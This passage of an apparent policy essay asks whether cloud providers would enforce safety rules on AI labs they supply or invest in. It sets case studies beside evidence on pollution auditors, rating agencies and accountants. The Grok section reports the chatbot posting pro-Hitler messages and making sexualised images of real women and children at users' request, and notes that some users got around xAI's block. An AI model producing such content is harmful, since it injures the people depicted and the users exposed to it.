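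Labs can also consider the risk of a halt before they sign a contract. Suppose two clouds offer the same chips for $10 billion, but only the first can halt a training run that lacks the required safety tests. If the lab sees a 10% chance of a halt that would cost it $3 billion, it faces an expected cost of $300 million, and the strict cloud has to cut its price by that much to compete. A lab that intends to obey the rules might still choose the lenient cloud because it can't be sure the strict one would judge it fairly. A lab with several suppliers can keep its ordinary work with the strict cloud and send its riskiest runs to the lenient one.

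There seems to be no public case of a lab choosing a provider for this reason, perhaps because of the chip shortage. When labs take every chip they can get, a provider can insist on terms that it would have to drop in a normal market. That makes this a good time to write safety clauses, particularly since Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon run until 2033 and 2036.

### The same rule for every major provider

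A rule that bound every large provider would leave the lab no lenient cloud to choose, but it is hard to decide which providers count as large. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which puts the total in operation at about 16 million H100 equivalents. If the five companies also owned 71% of the compute in operation, everyone else had 4.6 million H100 equivalents, more than two and a half times what OpenAI used.

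Much of that was already in use, in China or in clusters too small for frontier training. But a rule that covered only the five biggest owners would miss SpaceX and CoreWeave. It would make more sense to cover any cluster above a certain size, including sites that labs lease for themselves.

Providers could try to agree on such a rule without waiting for a law, but American competition law makes this risky. A company acting alone is mostly free to choose its customers. Jing explains that since a 2004 Supreme Court decision, *Verizon v. Trinko*, anyone challenging a refusal to deal has had to show that the company gave up profitable business in a way that makes sense only as an attempt to harm a competitor. Microsoft could probably defend suspending a lab over a documented violation. Google would have a harder time defending a suspension of Anthropic, which competes with Gemini.

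An agreement between competitors is different because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat a joint refusal to supply someone as an illegal boycott. Good intentions may not make such a refusal legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Cloud companies that jointly cut off a lab might have to rely on a similar argument. Their investments would make that argument look worse, because Microsoft and Amazon would profit from their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic if a smaller rival lost its chips.

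Cloud providers would face less risk if they agreed only on the standard format for usage reports that Heim and colleagues propose, and each decided alone how to respond to a violation. But the lab could then look for the most lenient provider.

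## What providers have done when major customers broke rules

Cloud companies have cut off customers who broke their rules. Amazon took a social network offline in 2021 with less than two days' notice, and Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. But there seems to be no public case of Microsoft, Amazon or Google limiting a frontier lab's compute on safety grounds.

The closest cases involve AI models that a provider resells, a fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI. In each, the provider may have acted as it did for reasons that had little to do with its investments.

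### Amazon and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, removed as few posts as it could. It had rented servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) since 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts by January 2021. Amazon had no known stake in Parler, and Parler's hosting fees can't have mattered much to AWS, which had about $45 billion of sales in 2020.

AWS bans "illegal, harmful, or offensive" use of its machines. AWS said it had complained to Parler for weeks about posts encouraging violence, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler's chief executive, however, said that AWS had seemed keen to do more business with his company during those weeks.

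On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump marched on Congress, and a deadly riot followed. AWS wrote to Parler on January 9 that it would suspend its account at the end of the next day, and did so overnight. Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

Parler sued, pointing to a clause in its contract that gave either side 30 days to fix a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service, because the next clause let AWS suspend or end the contract immediately if Parler was in breach. This standard contract gave AWS a lot of power, and a lab that promises to spend $110 billion has presumably negotiated better terms.

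The suspension worked, at least at first. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that eleven days later Parler had only a bare-bones web page that depended on a Russian-owned service. OpenAI has at least seven suppliers, so it would be much harder to take offline.

Parler claimed that AWS had acted for political reasons and to help Twitter, which had agreed in December 2020 to move its main service to AWS. Rothstein called the evidence for a conspiracy "dwindlingly slight". AWS wasn't yet hosting Twitter's feed, so it couldn't have suspended Twitter for similar posts. Public pressure better explains the timing, because AWS had tolerated the posts for weeks, then acted within four days of the riot, just after Twitter and Facebook had banned Trump.

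### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft moved more slowly against Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit that use. Microsoft announced a review on August 15 and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services on September 25, 50 days after the article.

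In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that reviewers had examined the company's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's content. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's article, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments.

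This case is a fairly good test of whether providers can police customers without reading their data. Microsoft's records were good enough to back up an accusation, but Microsoft apparently hadn't used them to find the problem itself.

The penalty was also narrow and late. Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to the Guardian's report, as excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the newspaper's article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS. If the data was moved then, the recordings had been gone for weeks when Microsoft acted.

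Microsoft had no known investment to protect, and whatever the unit paid must have been a tiny part of its revenue. But its employees were angry. The New Arab reports that a dozen had been fired or arrested after protests over Microsoft's role in the war, and that in February the Associated Press had published its own investigation of the military's use of Azure. Microsoft was probably both enforcing its terms and trying to end a scandal, though it's hard to be sure.

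Microsoft reacted differently when reporters raised the same rule about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Guardian and two other outlets found that ICE had tripled its data on Azure in about six months, to 1,400 terabytes, and appeared to be searching it with Microsoft's AI tools. According to PC Gamer, Microsoft pointed to the ban in its terms and said it didn't think ICE was breaking it.

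The evidence against ICE was weaker, because the leaked documents didn't show what the data was. Still, ICE belongs to a government that can investigate Microsoft and cancel its contracts. ICE spent tens of millions of dollars in total on Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and others, so its direct revenue was trivial to Microsoft. If Microsoft was lenient, politics is a better explanation than dependence on ICE's money.

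### The companies that host and sell Grok

Grok is the chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab. Microsoft sells access to Grok models through Azure but has no known stake in xAI. It put Grok 3 on Azure in May 2025 and was preparing to add Grok 4 in July when the chatbot posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X.

Microsoft delayed Grok 4's general release on Azure until September, though the model had come out on July 9. It normally put OpenAI's new models on Azure the day they came out. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025) reported that Microsoft's testers spent July attacking Grok 4 to find weaknesses, and that one source called some early results "very ugly." Microsoft planned to let only a handful of customers try the model.

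Microsoft's delay in selling xAI's Grok may be the best public example of a hyperscaler restricting a frontier lab's model for safety reasons. But Microsoft didn't limit xAI's computing power, so xAI could keep training models and running Grok on X. The delay also protected Microsoft's business customers, who wouldn't want a chatbot that produces Nazi content in their software.

When Microsoft did launch Grok 4, it warned buyers on the model's catalogue page, *Grok 4* (2025), that the model was "less aligned" than others in the same range and scored lower on safety tests.

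In January 2026 Grok caused a bigger scandal by making sexualised images of real women and children at users' request. Twenty-eight organisations asked Apple and Google to remove the Grok and X apps from their stores (Çelebi, 2026, *Advocacy groups slam Apple and Google for hosting Grok and X apps*). Three Democratic senators made the same request, and Lawfare reported that neither company responded. The Atlantic asked xAI's infrastructure suppliers, including Google, Oracle and Nvidia, about the images, and none commented (*The latest on Grok's gross AI deepfakes problem*).

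xAI imposed the restrictions itself, announcing on January 14 that it was blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Some users got around the block. Twelve days later, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general sent a letter demanding that xAI do more, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026).

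On February 27 Microsoft moved Grok 4 out of its trial phase and added a newer version, Grok 4.1 Fast. *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) warned customers that the newer version might be more likely than other Azure models to produce explicit or harmful content. Microsoft added a safety prompt to Grok 4.1 that customers can't turn off.

Microsoft now requires Grok 4.3 customers to use both safety instructions and its content filter, which it only recommended for Grok 4. It sells the model even though Microsoft's *grok-4.3* calls it "less safe" than others in the range and says the required safeguards probably won't remove all the risks. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over the images, according to Outlook India's *Weak Safeguards Were A Feature* (2026).

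Microsoft makes money from selling xAI's models, and Warren notes that it is keen to host everyone's AI, so a critic could say with some justification that it tolerates an unsafe lab for the money. But Azure's versions of Grok 4 and 4.3 produce only text, so they couldn't have made the images. Dropping them would have been a protest against xAI that X's users wouldn't have noticed.

Google and Oracle might have had more influence as suppliers of infrastructure, but xAI trains its models in its own data centres and may not have needed their services. Both companies also had political reasons to keep quiet. Lawfare reports that the State Department threatened Britain over its response to Grok, saying "nothing is off the table", and an American company could reasonably expect similar treatment.

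### Anthropic's providers and the Pentagon

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had previously used this label only for foreign companies such as Huawei, according to heise online's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft strengthen Anthropic's position*.

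Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell Claude, own shares in Anthropic and do business with the US military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had implied that nobody who works with the military could do business with Anthropic. If that were the rule, each company would have had to give up either its Pentagon contracts or Anthropic, a large and fast-growing customer.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon quickly chose a much narrower reading of the decision. Anthropic received formal notice on Wednesday, March 4. The next day, Microsoft announced that its lawyers had studied the decision and that Claude could stay available to every customer "other than the Department of War", according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon took the same position on Friday.

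A provider that wanted to protect its investment would have responded this way, but so would one with good legal advice and no investment. Anthropic argued that the law behind the label covers only the use of Claude in Defense Department contracts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon's own notice was limited to work that was a "direct part of" such contracts, according to Fortune (2026). The providers accepted the part of the order that clearly bound them.

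The case also differs from usual safety enforcement, because the government was punishing a lab for keeping its safety limits. Anyone who approves of those limits should be glad that the providers didn't drop Anthropic. But reading an order as narrowly as the law allows, as the providers did here, would be less welcome if a regulator told them to stop a dangerous training run. A safety rule would have to specify what a provider must stop doing, because the provider's lawyers will look for gaps.

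### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a check close to the kind under debate, a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed powerful models before their release. They set up its processes in 2021. According to a 2023 account by Microsoft, they agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review and put GPT-4 through one.

In the board's best-known failure, the provider reportedly broke the rule. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them or getting the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. OpenAI's lead lawyer disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central.

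Microsoft had put $3 billion into OpenAI by then, but the value of that stake doesn't explain the test very well. Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and wanted GPT-4 for its own search engine, Bing, so it seems to have been in more of a hurry than OpenAI. This differs from the usual worry, which is that a provider will go easy on a lab to protect the lab's growth. A more forgiving explanation is that this was an early test under a new procedure and someone at Microsoft didn't think a small trial counted as a release, though that would be a narrow definition of a release.

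A year later Microsoft helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive after the board dismissed him. Documents and testimony from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, add some detail about Microsoft's motives. Nadella told the jury in May 2026 that he had not known about the dismissal in advance, Courthouse News reported. By the day after the dismissal, he had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to take in Altman and any colleagues who followed him, according to California Insider.

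OpenAI's board had cited a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, along with concerns about safety protocols. Nadella said he couldn't get a straight answer from the board and found its explanation unconvincing. He also feared that OpenAI's staff would leave en masse, which The American Bazaar quotes him as calling "obviously bad for Microsoft".

Treating this as a refusal to enforce a safety rule would be unfair, because nobody asked Microsoft to suspend OpenAI's computing. The board also seems to have explained itself badly to Microsoft, the company whose support it most needed. Nadella's fear was reasonable too, since a mass departure could have scattered OpenAI's safety researchers along with everyone else.

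Microsoft's response to the 2023 crisis over OpenAI's board suggests that in another crisis it would first try to keep the lab's people together. It had a plan to do so within a day, before it knew whether the board's concerns were justified. By 2023 Microsoft's investments in OpenAI came to $13 billion, according to trial figures reported in Quartz (2026), and OpenAI's models were central to its products.

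Nadella's testimony deserves some skepticism because Microsoft was a defendant in Musk's suit, which alleged that OpenAI had enriched its "strategic partner". Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers kept reminding the jury that much of the dispute was older than the company's involvement. Microsoft had good reason to describe itself as a surprised bystander that stepped in to help. The draft papers for the new company are better evidence than Nadella's memory of his motives, because Microsoft's lawyers wrote them at the time.

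### Amazon's warning about Anthropic

The strongest evidence that a cloud company will raise concerns about a lab it has invested in comes from June 2026. Amazon's security researchers studied two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and were alarmed by what the models could do. Park (2026), in *Amazon CEO Sparked Government Crackdown on Anthropic AI Models*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took those concerns to the White House. The Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, also traces the crackdown to a phone call from Jassy.

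Amazon's chief executive went to the government about Anthropic in the same quarter that Amazon was investing another $10 billion in the company. Amazon was already one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, its main training host and a reseller of its models. Based on the earlier chapters, we would have expected Amazon to keep quiet or raise the matter privately with Anthropic.

Amazon's actions could still be consistent with the argument that financial ties make providers less willing to enforce safety rules. Anthropic hadn't broken a rule, so Amazon was passing on a security finding rather than enforcing anything. Jassy may not have expected the government to react so strongly. Amazon had also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which stood to gain if Anthropic had to pull its best models. No public evidence shows that this was Amazon's motive, and its stake in Anthropic was probably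 larger than its stake in OpenAI.

A simpler explanation is that Amazon was worried about being hacked. Its own cloud is one of the most attractive targets in the world, so it would suffer an unusually large share of the harm from a model that is good at breaking into computers. In the earlier inequality, *h*, the fraction of the harm that falls on the provider, is much higher for cyberattacks than for pandemics. If this explanation is right, Amazon's warning is good evidence that providers will report dangers that threaten them, but weaker evidence that they would report a lab for skipping its tests for biological weapons.

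Amazon also left the decision to the government, and it isn't known to have reduced Anthropic's computing power. This fits the expectation that a provider will report a lab more readily than suspend it, though the report had serious consequences for Anthropic.

### Comparing customers with and without ties

The table gives each provider's financial interest at the time and how long the provider took to act after the event that seems to have prompted the action.

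| Case | Provider's financial interest | What the provider did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler (2021) | Small hosting fees | Amazon suspended the account | 4 days after the riot |
| Unit 8200 (2025) | Cloud fees | Microsoft disabled some services | 50 days after the Guardian's article |
| ICE (2026) | Cloud fees, other federal business | Microsoft said it didn't believe there was a breach | No action |
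| Grok 4 (2025) | Sales of the model | Microsoft delayed the launch, then sold it with warnings | Held back from July to September |
| Grok's images (2026) | Sales of the model | Microsoft added more Grok models, with safeguards | No action against xAI |
| GPT-4 in India (2022) | $3bn invested, use in Bing | Microsoft reportedly skipped the joint review | Does not apply |
| Altman's dismissal (2023) | $13bn in investments, use in products | Microsoft helped to reverse it | 1 day to start drafting a new company |
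| Pentagon's label (2026) | Stakes, cloud contracts, resale | All three kept selling Claude outside the Pentagon | 1 to 2 days after notice |
| Amazon's warning (2026) | Stake, cloud contract, resale | Amazon told the White House | Not public |

Amazon withdrew services from Parler, and Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200. Neither company had a stake in the customer involved. No provider is known to have withdrawn services from an AI lab it partly owned. Ownership may explain the difference, but these cases don't establish that it does.

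But ownership was not the only difference between these customers and OpenAI and Anthropic. Parler and Unit 8200 were small customers, so cutting them off cost the providers almost nothing. The terms of service clearly banned what they were accused of, and the accusations were already in the news. None of the cases involving OpenAI or Anthropic has that combination. Isolating the effect of ownership would require two labs of similar size that broke the same rule on the same cloud, with the provider owning part of only one of them.

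Providers weren't consistent with customers they had no financial ties to, either. Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 but not ICE, though it owned no part of either. It kept Grok on sale during a scandal serious enough that 35 attorneys general wrote about it. Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, reported Anthropic to the White House. In these nine cases, whether the provider held a stake in the customer is a poor predictor of how the provider responded.

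Publicity and politics would better predict whether a provider acts, at least in the two cases where a customer was cut off. Amazon suspended Parler after the widely televised Capitol riot, and Microsoft acted on Unit 8200 after a newspaper investigation and protests by its own staff. ICE and Grok also drew bad publicity, but acting against them would have meant a fight with the US government or with Musk, who is close to it. This explanation fits both the customers that were punished and those that weren't, but it may be too easy, since almost any outcome can be attributed to some mix of pressure and politics afterward.

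In most cases, journalists, users or government officials found the problem. Providers found it themselves only with Grok 4 and Anthropic's two models, both times by testing a finished model. A reseller can test any model it sells, but not one that a lab is still training, which is when cutting off the chips would do the most good.

### Why the missing case proves little

Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) quotes Musk's threat to reclaim Anthropic's chips, but Musk isn't known to have carried it out. When he later stressed how easily SpaceX could end the deal, he was talking about the length of the lease, which he described as an initial 180 days, according to *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Only Has 180-Day Agreement With Anthropic* (2026).

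So the record contains one threat from a company that isn't a traditional cloud provider, and no known cut-off. This could be because providers were unwilling to act against labs. It could also be because no lab committed a violation serious enough to justify a suspension, because providers didn't learn of the violations that did occur, or because they did but had no legal duty to act and no contract clause to rely on.

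Suppose a provider willing to enforce its safety rules would act on half of the serious violations it learned about, and a reluctant one would act on 5%. If an observer thinks the two types are equally likely, then discovers that a provider knew about three violations and did nothing, the chance that this provider is willing falls from 50% to 13%.

Now suppose the three violations happened, but the provider had only a one-in-ten chance of learning about each. Its inaction then lowers the probability that it is willing to enforce its rules only slightly, from 50% to 47%. If there were no violations, the probability stays at 50%. Inaction can therefore be strong evidence that a provider is unwilling or almost no evidence, and outsiders can't tell which because they don't know how many violations there were or which ones the providers heard about.

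Cloud providers may have had occasion to enforce their rules against AI labs. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* carries a headline about Alabama investigating OpenAI over a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, after 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company. An incident like that might justify action by a cloud provider if the lab had broken its contract. But the contracts are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a provider had the right to act and didn't.

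Known cases are also a skewed sample. Rothstein's order exists because Parler sued, and the papers for Microsoft's planned new company became public because Musk sued. Smith wrote his memo after weeks of bad press. A lab and a provider that settled a disagreement quietly would have no reason to tell anyone. Microsoft already decides which customers wait for scarce chips, so if it once made OpenAI wait an extra month because of a late safety test, outsiders would have taken the delay for an ordinary shortage.

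## What happened when other industries let the checked party pay the checker

Cloud companies have hardly any record of policing AI labs, but accountants, credit-rating agencies and pollution auditors have checked the customers who pay them for decades. Researchers have tested whether these checkers go easy on clients who matter to their income, or stay strict because their reputation is worth more than the fee. Roughly, checkers go easy when clients can shop around and nobody rechecks the work, and are more likely to stay strict when they are large and the people they mislead can sue.

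### When a gatekeeper works

The standard theory comes from *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), a law article about when the law should punish people who could have prevented misconduct but neither committed it nor gained most from it. Examples include accountants whose clients commit fraud and employers who hire people without permission to work.

He thought this made sense under four conditions. The misconduct must be serious and hard to deter by punishing the wrongdoer directly. The gatekeeper must not already have enough reason to step in. It must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or which other gatekeepers it could turn to. And the law must be able to make the gatekeeper look for misconduct at a reasonable cost.

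Cloud companies meet only some of these conditions well. A skipped safety test can be serious, and a provider with a stake in the lab may have too little reason of its own to act. But a lab with several suppliers can move its work from one to another, and a provider can't easily tell whether the lab skipped a test.

The strategy also depends on the gatekeeper gaining less from misconduct than the wrongdoer does. An accountant earns about the same fee whether or not the client's profits are real, so a fairly small penalty should be enough to make the accountant refuse. Microsoft, however, would collect about a quarter of any value OpenAI gained by cutting corners, on top of its rent.

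### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the checker comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got work and were paid.

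Since 1996, Gujarat had required its dirtier factories to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent the regulator a report. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports.

But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees for textile plants, which made up most of the sample. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

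The experiment covered 473 factories in two regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor came.
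- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The first three rows below cover all the pollutants. The last two cover only suspended particles, an air pollutant that damages the lungs, and count readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

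| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | About 85% | About 67% |
| Repeat readings within the limit | About 56% | About 62% |
| Gap between them | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

So the reform cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths, though auditors in the reformed system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit.

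Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked in the reformed system. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. Comparing each firm's reports with the repeat readings gives a similar result, but the evidence is weaker because the sample is much smaller.

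The factories also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the group under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the overall difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

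Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports exposed these factories to the harshest penalties. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up over 70% of the regulator's responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest auditing reduced pollution where a regulator was ready to punish it. A cloud company's honest report would probably achieve much less if the regulator receiving it lacked such powers.

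### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show which change made the auditors more honest, because random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat inspections all began at the same time for every factory in the reformed group. The accuracy bonus was added a year later.

Two comparisons offer clues, though neither was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at factories in the old system, perhaps because they realised their work there might be rechecked too.

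Higher pay alone probably didn't make auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. They argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money without doing the work properly, and one who faces checks but still needs factories to hire it has a reason to stay lenient.

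A government could randomly assign AI auditors and pay them centrally, but it would struggle to do the same with a lab's cloud provider because few companies can supply the chips. Repeat measurement looks easier to copy. A second party could check a provider's usage figures, much as the colleges rechecked the factories, though it would need access to the provider's meters.

The bunching just under the limit should also worry anyone who plans to use compute thresholds. A provider could report a training run as just under a threshold by choosing a low estimate of how much of the chips' capacity it used. Hundreds of readings made the pattern obvious in Gujarat, but only a few labs train models near such a threshold, so a regulator might wait years for enough reports to detect similar bunching.

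The Gujarat auditors were mostly small firms little known outside the industry, and Microsoft has much more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with a few big checkers may produce better work, but they doubt that this is enough without a regulator, given recent American history, much of which concerns credit ratings.

### Ratings after bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. A better rating usually lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors originally paid for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival S&P did the same in July 1974, so for about four years issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

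Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This increase lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

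S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had just decided its old standards were too harsh, its ratings of the other bonds should have risen too.

Higher ratings from agencies that work for the issuer could also be accurate, because those agencies may see more of the company's private information. HKUST's *When Credit Ratings Predict Fraud* (2025) uses Parmalat, an Italian dairy company that collapsed in a fraud, to argue that agencies with this access can spot trouble that outside analysts miss. Agencies that charged issuers also seem to have become better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors, which would be odd if they had only been selling higher ratings.

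Microsoft could make a similar argument about OpenAI. It knows more than most outsiders about what OpenAI runs on its machines, but this knowledge helps the public only if Microsoft reports problems when it finds them.

### Kinder ratings for the biggest issuers

Jiang and colleagues point out that their result fits research by He, Qian and Strahan on mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that banks create from pools of home loans. A bank divides each pool into slices with different levels of risk, and a rating agency grades each slice. A few large issuers brought the agencies much of this business, so the market for these securities resembles the cloud market more closely than the market for ordinary corporate bonds does.

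He, Qian and Strahan couldn't observe what an unbiased rating would have been, so they compared what investors paid for similar slices from large and small issuers. In the boom years from 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher interest on the large issuers' slices, which later lost more of their value. This suggests that the agencies had been more lenient with their biggest customers and that investors partly allowed for it. The evidence is indirect, though, and large issuers' loans may have been worse in ways the comparison missed.

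Duflo and colleagues cite two more studies with similar evidence. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than its ratings team, which was more concerned with winning business, and that the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades. A cloud provider might have the same problem if it left decisions about a lab to the people who manage the lab's account.

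Having investors pay doesn't remove the conflict. The theory in Chaigneau and Sahuguet's *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026) predicts that investor-paid ratings will reveal as much as possible about a company, because investors want ratings that help them trade at a profit. But investors who already own a bond want it rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that people acting as raters leaned towards their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

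Rating agencies with the same business model also differ a lot. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. So who pays for a rating explains at most part of how honest it is.

Adding a second checker may help more than changing how the first is paid. According to CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014), S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk once Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began covering the same companies. Issuers still paid S&P, but investors could now compare its ratings with those from Egan-Jones.

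### When an owner has shares in the company being rated

Most of this research concerns fees, but cloud providers also own shares in the labs. The closest evidence on ownership comes from *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015). From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. They also owned large stakes in companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

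Moody's rated those companies' bonds more favourably than S&P did, and the difference grew with the size of the investors' holdings and how long they had held them. The companies' own characteristics didn't explain the difference, and Moody's ratings were no more informative than S&P's.

This is worrying for AI because Moody's financial tie was so indirect. The shares in the study belonged to Moody's owners, so Moody's itself had little to gain if their price rose. Microsoft owns its OpenAI shares directly, which would probably create a stronger bias, but nobody seems to have measured it.

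*Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, also found that Moody's ratings became more generous than S&P's after Moody's listed its shares in 2000, particularly for clients with whom it had a greater conflict of interest. The higher ratings were not clearly better at predicting default. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have outside shareholders who watch their quarterly growth, so they probably face similar pressure.

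### Accountants who were tougher on big clients

The main contrary evidence comes from auditing. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000), a draft of a paper published in 2001, found that auditors were stricter with their most important clients.

An older theory held that big accounting firms are more independent because they depend little on any one client. The largest client of each of America's five biggest firms accounted for less than 0.2% of the total sales of all the companies the firm audited. But local offices ran the audits, and losing a big client could mean staff cuts and lower pay for partners there. The average client accounted for about 8% of its local office's total by the researchers' measure. If dependence on clients made auditors lenient, the leniency should show up in these offices.

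The study covered 6,747 American companies that used one of the big firms in the 1996 financial year. It matched each company to one of 499 local offices and then ran two main tests.

The first covered 2,439 companies that were losing money or using up cash. Auditors must issue a "going concern" warning if they have substantial doubt that a company can survive another year. A warning can make a client look for another auditor, so an office that depends on that client has a reason not to issue one. The auditors issued 224 warnings. A client's odds of getting one rose by about 13% for every extra 10 percentage points in its share of its office's total, after adjustment for financial health and earlier warnings. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

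The second test measured accruals, the part of a company's profit that it hasn't received in cash. Some accruals depend on managers' estimates, which managers can use to make profits look better or smoother. Among 4,952 companies, those that mattered more to their auditor's office had smaller accruals of this kind. When a client's share of the office was one standard deviation higher, these accruals were about 5% below the average. That effect is small but statistically much clearer.

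Reynolds and Francis think auditors were protecting themselves, because a bad audit of a famous client does more damage to a firm's reputation and leads to bigger lawsuits. They calculated that if shareholders sued over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors, the claim would exceed the worldwide annual revenue of any of the five firms.

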